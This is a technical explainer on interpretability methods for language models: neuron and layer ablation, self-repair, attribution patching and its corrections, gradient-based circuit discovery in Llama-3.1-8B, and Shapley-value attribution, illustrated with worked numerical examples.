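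In GPT-2, much of layer 0's importance seems to come from the first MLP block, which in effect completes the word embedding that every later layer relies on. The number of later layers cannot fully explain the spike in damage at layer 0. In Mamba-style models, which replace attention with a recurrent state, a change at layer 0 also passes through every later layer, but Abbes and colleagues found that layer 0 accounted for a much smaller share of the damage.

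Removing a whole layer can badly damage a model even if each of its neurons has only a tiny effect. Suppose zeroing all 14,336 neurons in a layer raises the loss by 5, which would ruin the model. If the neurons contributed equally and their effects were additive, each would account for 0.00035 of the increase, not far above the floor of 0.0001 that Mishra estimated.

A single neuron's share can be far smaller if the loss grows faster than the change in the stream. Suppose the loss rises with the square of that change. If the neurons write in unrelated directions, the squared lengths of their outputs add up, and each neuron again accounts for 0.00035. But if they all write in the same direction, removing the whole layer makes a change 14,336 times as long as removing one neuron, and raises the loss about 206 million times as much. Removing one neuron then raises the loss by only 0.000000024.

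Real layers are less uniform. In GPT-2 Small, Nandan and colleagues found that zeroing a minority of first-layer neurons together did most of the damage, while zeroing the others did little. Bypassing a layer, like zero ablation, also removes any constant offset. Losing the offset can't be the only reason for the damage, because McGrath and colleagues found their large early-layer effects with resampling, which keeps most of it.

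### Small sets whose removal breaks the model

A few units are much more important than this arithmetic suggests. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for them in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added strong noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 units.

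| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The critical units were mostly in the layers near the input and output, and within these layers mostly in the MLP down-projection. The middle layers had few. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, zeroing the critical units reduced scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. Zeroing up to 1,000 units chosen by activation size or gradient raised perplexity only modestly.

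These units are probably not neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion of them in Qwen2.5-72B, which has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons. A unit in the down-projection appears to be one coordinate of the block's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes. Still, some single neurons may be just as critical. Qin and colleagues cite work on "super weights", single down-projection weights whose removal can ruin a model. Each one multiplies the activation of one neuron, so zeroing that neuron also removes the weight's contribution.

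Qin and colleagues say that zeroing any one critical unit does little and that the model collapses only when the whole set is zeroed. Their curves do not establish this, because they zeroed the units cumulatively. If the third unit in the ranking could break the model alone, the curve would also stay flat for two units and then jump. Zeroing each unit separately, and then all but one, leaving out each unit in turn, would distinguish the two cases.

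Either way, such units are a poor explanation of any particular behaviour, because removing them destroys everything the model can do. Qin and colleagues also found the same units with texts in five languages.

### Self-repair

Later layers can also offset part of the damage from an ablation. McGrath and colleagues call one form of this the Hydra effect. In their 32-layer Chinchilla model, they measured how much each layer directly raised the logit of the model's preferred token. They then ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output from each of 15 other prompts, and measured again.

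In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the preferred token, an effect they call erasure, and after the ablation these layers lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the direct effect of removing a layer is to lower the logit by 1, the output then falls by only about 0.3.

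At some depths, the size of the later layers' response closely tracked the size of the direct effect that ablation removed. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between the two explained 92% of the variance when an attention layer was ablated. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had previously suspected of teaching models to compensate for missing parts.

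Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair by later components is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured this by resampling each head's output, focusing on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, later components added back more than the ablation had removed, so the correct token's logit rose.

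Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor after it, and no other component responding, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the loss in direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later attention or MLP block has changed its output.

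Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

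Individual neurons also contribute to the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons had been lowering the correct logit and did so less after the ablation. But the neurons that responded most differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. This is one reason the effect of ablating a component can be erratic even if the component's own contribution is stable.

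In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one by one from Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens suppressed them less, until almost no suppression was left by the tenth removal. The backup response did not appear when the researchers cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads, so whatever triggers it must travel at least partly by other routes.

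### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that certain later components already counteract a signal in the undisturbed model, in proportion to its strength. They attribute most apparent repair to the loss of this counteraction when the signal is removed, rather than to a reaction to damage.

They tested this on a task where the model reads a statement and answers "True" or "False". They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. For each model, they kept 478 to 598 pairs that it judged correctly. They measured the output by the verdict margin, which is the average logit of several spellings of the right answer minus the same average for the wrong answer.

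A few core neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement and measured how much of the margin, summed over both statements, disappeared.

| Model | Layers of the core neurons | Share of the margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18 (one neuron) | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 28 and 33 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22 and 24 | 54.9% |
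| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19 and 20 | 56.6% |

A single neuron among roughly 459,000 in Llama was responsible for half of the margin, so not all neurons have tiny effects. But every core neuron is in the middle or late part of its model. Ahmad and colleagues looked for core neurons among components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Early neurons mostly affect the output indirectly, so this search may have missed them.

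To compare ablations, they express each replacement value as a dose. Let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with ã gives the dose

λ = 2(m − ã) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and the average over the dataset is 2. Mean ablation then gives a dose of 0, but zero ablation gives −2, which pushes the activation well past its value on the false statement. For another pair, with activations of 2.4 and 2.2, mean ablation gives a dose of −3 and zero ablation gives −23.

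Ablation applies a different dose to each pair, and the researcher doesn't choose these doses. In the experiments, the dose from mean ablation averaged close to 0 but was as large as 5.1 for individual pairs. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements had a roughly even chance of drawing a replacement from the same class, which changed little, or from the opposite class, which reversed the signal.

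Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the margin. To do so, they replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, holding the core at the mirror-image dose there, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. The components included MLP neurons and directions inside attention heads. The contribution of a component r approximately followed a straight line,

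E(λ) = own + γ λ,

where "own" is what r contributes independently of the core and γ measures how strongly r responds to it. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay. Take a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. It contributes −1 in the undisturbed model, +0.5 at a dose of 0 and +2 at a dose of −1. A researcher who sees only the first two numbers might conclude that the component switched on to repair the damage, when it was on the same line throughout.

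Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was within 9% of the component's range, and the out-of-sample R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across models. They also tested GPT-2 Small on completing a sentence with the right name. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test showed the same pattern, all of them counterweights.

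The product of Jacobians predicts this for small changes, and here it holds approximately even when the core's signal is completely reversed. The model's weights partly predict the slopes. γ tended to be larger when the core's output vector better matched a component's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but the weights did not predict its sign.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, much less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda estimated. The figures are hard to compare because the interventions differ. Replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar prompt does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, while removing a head's output often does.

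The dose account is persuasive for this task, but it covers only one kind of question and one token position. Ahmad and colleagues chose most of the components for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. Their tests at two intermediate doses show that the response is smooth but don't establish that it is exactly linear, and it levelled off beyond a full reversal. They acknowledge that a component could contribute nothing in the undisturbed model and become active only after an ablation. The backup heads in Pythia-410M might be an example, though *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* does not test them at a series of doses.

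The dose formula has an additional problem for early neurons because, as with counterfactual patching, many of them have nearly the same activation on both prompts. The denominator a′ − a is then close to zero, so the dose becomes enormous, or undefined if the activations are identical. An enormous dose here means that the neuron carries almost none of the difference between the prompts, not that the ablation changes its activation by a large amount. Most of what the ablation changes is therefore unrelated to the verdict.

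### Repair after early and late ablations

An early ablation leaves more layers in which self-repair could happen, but none of these studies shows that later layers offset early changes more than late ones. If they did, self-repair would be a good explanation for the small effects of early neurons.

Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair cannot show whether later layers offset the ablation of an early neuron, because it starts from the direct effect that a component loses. An early neuron at any token before the last has no direct effect to lose, so the formula gives a "self-repair" equal to the whole change in the logit, even if no later component has offset anything. McGrath and colleagues had a similar problem with early layers, whose direct effects were close to zero, and found a clear relationship between loss and compensation only at intermediate depths.

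The known repairing components are in late layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) notes that all eight documented backup heads for the name-completion task are in layers 9–11, the last three layers of GPT-2 Small. These heads may also respond to early ablations, and researchers may have missed repairing components in earlier layers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that previous studies looked for repair in components' direct contributions to the output, a measure that becomes less reliable further from the final layer. Backup heads are also hard to find by ablating them one at a time. Even among heads in layers 9–11, the effects of single ablations separated backup heads from others with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring the effects again after removing the main heads raised the score to 0.91.

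Rushing and Nanda note informally that some more basic components did not seem to undergo self-repair, namely heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Previous-token heads are typically in early layers, so there may be less self-repair there, but they give no measurements.

The only direct comparison between depths comes from transformers that make predictions from tables of data, not from language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped one layer at a time in these transformers and measured how well the answer could be decoded after each remaining layer. Performance dropped and then recovered when a middle or late layer was skipped, but when an early layer was skipped, it recovered in only one model. If language models behave the same way, later layers repair less of the damage from early ablations than from late ones, and the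 small effects of ablating early neurons must have causes other than repair.

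## Screening neurons with gradients before ablating them

Ablating neurons one at a time takes a lot of computing, especially in early layers. The first eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B have 114,688 neurons, so a 20-token prompt has about 2.3 million combinations of neuron and position to test. At 100 runs of the model per second, that takes 6.4 hours for one prompt and almost a month for 100 prompts. Ablating each neuron at all 20 tokens at once would cut the month to 32 hours, but it would not show at which token a neuron matters. Testing late neurons takes less computing because a researcher can store the results of the earlier layers and recompute only what comes after the ablation, which for a neuron in layer 2 is nearly the whole model.

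Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate which neurons matter, and then ablate only the most promising ones.

### Attribution patching

The simplest such estimate is attribution patching. It treats the output measure m as a straight-line function of the neuron's activation a, with the slope that m has at the current activation:

m(ã) ≈ m(a) + (ã − a) × ∂m/∂a.

Subtracting m(a) from both sides gives the estimated effect of replacing a with ã:

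estimated effect = (ã − a) × ∂m/∂a.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0, the replacement value is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.3. The estimate is then (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.3 = −0.45.

One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons. A neuron adds the vector a v to the residual stream, so the gradient of m with respect to a is v · G, where G is the gradient of m with respect to the stream just after the neuron's layer. Following an ablation forwards means multiplying the change it makes by the Jacobian of each later block, separately for each neuron. A backward pass multiplies the same Jacobians starting from the output, which gives one G per layer and token that can be used for every neuron there. With counterfactual patching, each pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 pairs take 300 passes. Zero ablation needs only one forward pass per prompt,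 because the replacement value is already known.

The estimate is poor where the slope changes a lot between a and ã. Kramár and colleagues found that this often happens in attention. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens and scores one 8 points above the other, so the softmax gives the higher-scoring token an attention weight of 0.9997. If patching makes the scores equal, that weight falls to 0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.003, less than a hundredth of the true change.

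Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This works for patches to the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head calculates its scores. It doesn't help with a neuron in an earlier layer whose effect has to pass through a saturated head in a later one.

A neuron's own nonlinearity causes no such error if the researcher measures the neuron's activation after the nonlinearity. Suppose the nonlinearity sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the neuron's input is −1 on the original prompt and 2 on the matched one. The gradient with respect to the input is zero on the original prompt, so an estimate based on the input would be zero. After the nonlinearity, the activation changes from 0 to 2, so the estimate is twice the gradient with respect to the activation.

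### When routes cancel

Another kind of failure occurs when a neuron's effects along different routes nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.95, so the total effect is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate is

1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025,

which is a twentieth of the true effect. If the gradient understates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate is 0.0975, about twice the true effect. Overestimates do little harm, because the researcher will ablate the neuron and find out. A neuron with an estimate near zero never gets that far.

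This problem affects early neurons more because they have many routes through later blocks, while a neuron in the last layer has only its direct route. The errors also compound along a route. If the gradient overstates each block's response by 2%, it overstates the effect along a route through ten blocks by 22%.

Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons for which attribution patching had badly underestimated the importance. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so later blocks had cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, like every early neuron at a token before the final one, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

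### GradDrop and the tests on Pythia

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues carried out the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with other fast substitutes for ablation. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their neuron tests covered three kinds of prompt:

- a pair about cities, in which the model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" and the matched prompt is about Beijing
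- a pair of unrelated passages from a large text collection
- 100 pairs in which the next word should be "a" in one prompt and "an" in the other.

They measured next-token loss and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the neurons with the largest effects and confirm those effects by real patching. The alternatives included patching neurons in random order and patching random groups, then searching within the groups that had large effects. Attribution patching was clearly the most efficient. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated passages, so its success does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

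To deal with cancellation, they added a procedure called GradDrop:

1. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This removes every route that goes through the layer.
2. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every neuron from the altered gradient, and take its absolute value.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
4. For each neuron, add up the L values and divide by L − 1. (The divisor is not L because the estimate is always zero when the dropped layer is the neuron's own.)

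Suppose the neuron with an estimate of 0.0025 is in layer 1 of a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Dropping layer 8 gives 1.00, dropping layer 1 gives zero, and dropping each of the other ten layers gives 0.0025. These add up to 1.025, and dividing by 11 gives 0.093. This is almost twice the true effect, but 37 times the original estimate, which may be enough for the researcher to test the neuron.

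The correction gets weaker in deeper models. With 32 layers, the same neuron scores only 0.035. The correction also fails if both cancelling routes pass through the same layer, because dropping that layer removes both routes. This could easily happen to an early-layer neuron at an earlier token, because its effect has to pass through attention to reach the final position.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the worst-missed neurons on the city prompts. It helped less over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be prompt-specific and mostly disappears when the researcher averages absolute estimates. It also takes more compute, since it needs L backward passes, or about half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

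No correction guarantees that a screen has found every important neuron. Kramár and colleagues therefore added a statistical check based on random subsets. They set aside the top-ranked neurons (1,024 in their examples), then repeatedly patched random sets of the others, including each neuron with a probability of, say, 1%. For each neuron, they compared the average effect of the sets that contained it with that of the sets that did not. If effects add up, the difference is the neuron's own effect.

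If the two averages differ by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01, the researcher can be 99% confident that the neuron's effect is smaller than about 0.043. The largest such bound among the remaining neurons limits how important a missed neuron could be.

This check is useful for ruling out large missed effects but not for measuring typical ones. If the effects of the random sets have a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the standard error to 0.00001 would take about 100 million runs.

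For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching, on a single pair of prompts, and ordinary attribution patching on a larger set. They suggest confirming the top neurons by real patching, and running the subset check if missing an important neuron would matter. They expect gradients to work better for neurons than for whole layers, because the straight-line approximation is more accurate for smaller changes.

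These tests compare rankings, so they do not show whether an estimate such as −0.45 is close to the true size of the effect. They also pool neurons from all layers, so a method could do well overall and still miss many important early neurons. The city prompts probably involve early neurons, since earlier research suggests that early MLP blocks contribute to factual recall.

### Removing layer normalisation

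Layer normalisation was a plausible cause of the remaining errors, because every change to the stream passes through it many times. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing it from GPT-2. They went through the normalisations one at a time, replacing the standard deviation in each with a constant and then fine-tuning the model. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals.

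They then compared attribution patching with real patching on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. Removing normalisation did not clearly help. The accuracy score fell by an average of 0.026 across layers, meaning larger errors, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. Most of the errors must therefore come from other nonlinear parts of the model, such as attention and the MLP blocks.

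Normalisation should matter even less for a single neuron, although the result may not carry over directly because Baroni and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at a token, which is a far larger change. Normalisation is nearly linear for changes that are small compared with the stream, so the gradient already describes it well. Kramár and colleagues considered holding the normalisation's divisor fixed during the backward pass, and concluded for similar reasons that this would help with large patches but generally not with neurons.

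### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients deals with a changing slope by averaging the gradient at several points between the replacement value and the actual activation. With n points, the estimate is

(ã − a) × (1/n) × [sum of ∂m/∂a at ã + (i/n)(a − ã), for i = 1 to n].

Suppose that m = 0.075a² in the example above. The gradient is still 0.3 at a = 2.0, but it falls to 0.075 at a = 0.5. The true effect of the replacement is −0.28. Attribution patching gives −0.45, while integrated gradients with ten points gives −0.30. Using more points brings the integrated gradients estimate closer to the true effect.

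If researchers vary only one neuron's activation, gradients at enough points between its original and ablated values give the exact effect of ablating it. But each neuron then needs its own runs, which takes at least as much compute as ablation. To score all neurons with a handful of backward passes, researchers have to vary many neurons together, so each neuron's score also depends on the others.

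Integrated gradients can detect neurons that single ablations miss. In the earlier toy case, where twenty neurons together keep a later unit switched on, removing any one has no effect, and the gradient at the starting point is also zero. Integrated gradients shrinks all twenty activations together, so the unit switches off along the way and each neuron gets a twentieth of the credit. However, if the threshold is steep, ten sample points along the path may all miss it, which is one reason the method can be noisy.

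RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if several nonlinear parts were linear. To do this, it holds the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor fixed at their values on the prompt. The MLP's SiLU function multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that number fixed too.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever two varying quantities multiply each other, as they do in a gated MLP block. Suppose the two factors are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12, twice the product. Without the halving, the credit would double at each gated block on a route, so a route through five of them would get 32 times the right credit. Early neurons have the longest routes, so they would be affected most.

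RelP doesn't estimate the effect of an ablation in the way attribution patching does. It holds attention weights fixed, so it credits a neuron for the information that later heads copy, but not for influencing where those heads attend. An early neuron whose main role is to help a later head attend to the right word could therefore score close to zero.

### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues used both methods to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored every neuron at every token position on 300 pairs of prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", using the logit difference between the two verb forms as the measure. To test a circuit on 40 new pairs, they kept the k highest-scoring neurons and replaced all the others with their means. They also tried ablating only the circuit. Keeping only a perfect circuit would preserve the whole logit difference,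 and ablating it would leave none.

With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to this on both tests. Integrated gradients needed somewhat more neurons and ten times as many backward passes. RelP also did well when Arora and colleagues compared each activation with zero instead of using matched prompts.

These small circuits depend on measuring neurons before the down-projection mixes their signals. The measurement point also affects which layers appear to matter. The highest-scoring coordinates of the block outputs were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

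Even so, early neurons seem to contribute little to agreement. For prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list about 100 of the top-scoring combinations of neuron and position, and none is below layer 12. One likely reason is that the word embedding, which the test leaves intact, already encodes that "secretaries" is plural, so the model needs little help from early neurons to recognise the plural. Early neurons may also respond to particular nouns, so each neuron matters on only a few of the 300 pairs and has a small average score.

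Early neurons are much more prominent in a task that involves recalling facts. Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Eight of the 23 are in layers 0 to 6, including two in the first layer, one associated with the word "state" and one mainly with Houston.

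The "Dallas" group consists of the first-layer Houston neuron and a layer 5 neuron for places in Texas. When Arora and colleagues multiplied both activations by the same number, the model's top answer changed, so two early neurons together can have a large effect on a specific prompt. But the researchers chose each group's multiplier from a range of −4 to 4, and multiplying by most values in that range is either a much stronger intervention than ablation or an amplification of the signal. Of the six groups, only the "state" group, half of which is in early layers, did not change the top answer.

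They also tested one neuron alone, in layer 23, on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, multiplying its activation by some number between 0 and 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This is a clear single-neuron effect, but the neuron is far from the early layers.

Arora and colleagues manually excluded 12 neurons from these circuits. All 12 were always active and appeared for every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no task-specific information. Four are in early layers (2, 5, 6 and 7).

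Such neurons rank highly because, without a matched prompt, the score is the activation multiplied by the gradient. Like zero ablation, this counts a neuron's constant offset as part of its effect. Comparing each activation with its mean would exclude such neurons more systematically. Excluding them makes a circuit easier to interpret, but the model may still need them. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the remaining neurons are specific to the task.

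### Matryoshka attribution

The methods described so far score neurons, then test the top-scoring set. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the scores so that the top-scoring set preserves the behaviour, whatever its size.

Each unit starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random budget k and gives every unit a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to k, and units with higher scores get higher weights. For three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 if k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 if k is 2. A weight of 0.25 means the unit's activation is 25% its own value and 75% its value on the matched prompt. The method runs the model with these mixtures, measures how well they preserve the behaviour, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. It is named after Russian dolls because its sets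 of units fit inside each other.

After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the method's scores are, on average, a version of integrated gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path. With further training, the scores also reflect how units behave when others are partly missing.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how much of a behaviour survives as the researcher keeps more and more of the top-ranked units. A score of 1 roughly means that all of it survives however many units are kept, though scores can be higher because a partial model may favour the right answer more strongly than the full one. Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the official leaderboard for connections between components, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. It also had the highest score for MLP neurons in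 Llama-3.1-8B. On a second measure, which gives more weight to small sets, it sometimes scored slightly worse than integrated gradients.

The comparison supports the view that gradients work better for neurons than for larger units. On addition problems, attribution patching scored 0.14 for attention heads and MLP blocks, slightly worse than a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored 1.20. For neurons, attribution patching scored 1.00 and integrated gradients 0.99. The two methods were also almost equal for neurons on subject-verb agreement.

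RelP did less well here, averaging 0.72 on the validation data for heads and MLP blocks, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten points. AttnLRP, a similar method that also passes credit through the attention weights, scored 1.32. This suggests that fixing the attention weights can hide important components, though nobody has shown that it hides early neurons.

Exact ablation did not produce the best ranking either. Arora, Acharya and colleagues patched heads and MLP blocks one at a time and ranked them by effect. Matryoshka attribution did better on all 12 combinations of model and task, by an average of 0.92, and needed only 500 training steps, while exact patching took at least 63,000 runs. As with the twenty neurons, a unit's effect when everything else is intact can be a poor guide to whether it belongs in the set that the model needs.

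Redundancy may not be the whole explanation. Exact patching also did worse than integrated gradients on average, but on the validation data the entire gap came from the name-completion task in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods did about equally well on the same task in GPT-2, even though researchers have documented backup heads there.

### Measurable neurons and typical neurons

Mishra found that the effects of single neurons were too small to measure and that their rankings barely repeated between two halves of the data. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with similar gradient-based scores and found about 200 that reproduce a behaviour. These results are compatible because the studies differ in several ways.

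| | Qwen (Mishra) | Llama (neuron circuits) | Pythia (attribution patching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Worked solutions to maths problems | Subject-verb agreement | Countries, unrelated text, "a" or "an" |
| Output measure | Average loss on reasoning tokens | Logit difference at one token | Loss at one token |
| Neurons of interest | The typical neuron | The top few hundred | Those with the largest effects |
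| Test | Whether single scores repeat | Whether the set reproduces the behaviour | Whether single estimates match real patching |

The choice of output measure alone makes a large difference to a neuron's measured effect. If a neuron affects only one token in a 300-token solution, its effect on that token is 300 times its average effect per token across the solution.

The tasks also probably differ in how many neurons they involve. Agreement depends on one property of one word, and every prompt of a given type has the same structure. A maths solution requires many abilities, and a neuron that helps with one step may not help with the others.

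The choice of neurons also matters. Mishra's median describes the typical neuron, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only a tiny fraction of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, counted at each position.

A successful set is also only weak evidence about the scores of individual neurons. If 200 neurons reproduce a behaviour, the screen has included the right neurons, but their order within the set has no effect on the result. Some could be useless as long as the others are enough. In the agreement list, the estimated contributions range from about 0.5 logits for the top neuron to 0.03 for the last. Yavuz found rounding discrepancies of 0.125 to 0.5 logits in bfloat16, so a single ablation at that precision might detect the top neuron but not the last, even though both could belong in the circuit.

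Some single neurons do have measurable effects. Besides the layer 23 neuron, Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, one at a time, on 1,000 passages, and each ablation clearly increased the loss. These results contradict the claim that single-neuron effects are never measurable, but not Mishra's finding about typical neurons. They also provide little evidence about early layers, because entropy neurons are in the last layer. The best early example from gradient screening is the "Dallas" group, two neurons that the researchers changed together.

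A low gradient score is therefore weak evidence that an early neuron doesn't matter. The neuron's effects along different routes may cancel, a saturated attention head may hide them, or the neuron may respond to a word that both matched prompts contain. The gradient may also be inaccurate, since Lee found that bfloat16 and float32 gradients were almost unrelated in the lower third of one model on long prompts. Computing the gradients in float32 removes most of the rounding error, and ablating a random sample of low-scoring early neurons would show how many important ones the screen missed.

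## Ablating groups or other units instead of single neurons

Even an exact ablation can miss a neuron's contribution if another neuron can produce the same effect. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two neurons, A and B, is active. When both are active, removing only one changes nothing because the other is enough. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

Ablating neurons together can hide effects that ablating them separately would show. If neuron A raises the output by 1 and neuron B lowers it by 1, ablating either one changes the output, but ablating both does not. The table shows how much the output falls in each case, with negative numbers for rises. It also includes a case where the output is 1 only if both neurons are active.

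| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both neurons are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| The neurons oppose each other | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 and −1 |

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To apply it here, we ablate both neurons, restore them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it is restored. If either neuron alone is enough to produce the behaviour, the first one restored gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, so in this case each neuron's value is one half.

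For n neurons, let V(S) be the output when only the neurons in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × [sum of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) over all n! orders],

where S contains the neurons that return before i in a given order. The values always add up to the effect of ablating all n neurons. Single-neuron effects don't: they add up to 0 in the first row of the table and 2 in the second, although the joint effect is 1 in both. In the earlier example of twenty neurons that jointly keep a later unit switched on, each neuron has an effect of zero by itself but a Shapley value of one twentieth.

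However, Shapley values are the same in the first two rows, so they don't show whether the model can do without A. They also depend heavily on how the model behaves when many of its neurons are ablated. In about half of all orders, at least half of the other neurons are still ablated when a given neuron is restored. If the model produces nonsense in that state, much of the neuron's Shapley value reflects its effect in a model that no longer works.

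Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of intact and ablated neurons, about a million for 20 neurons. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from a random sample of the orders in which neurons can be ablated, a method called multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. The paper applies it to individual neurons only in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In a network with 200 hidden neurons, trained with a penalty on large weights, zeroing the 40 highest-valued neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and zeroing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, zeroing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%. Training can therefore affect how widely a task is spread over a network's neurons.

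They also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. It uses two experts per layer for each token. Estimating the values of all 256 experts from 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one GPU. The first eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B have 448 times as many neurons as Mixtral has experts, so estimating their values would take about 11 years if each neuron took as long as an expert.

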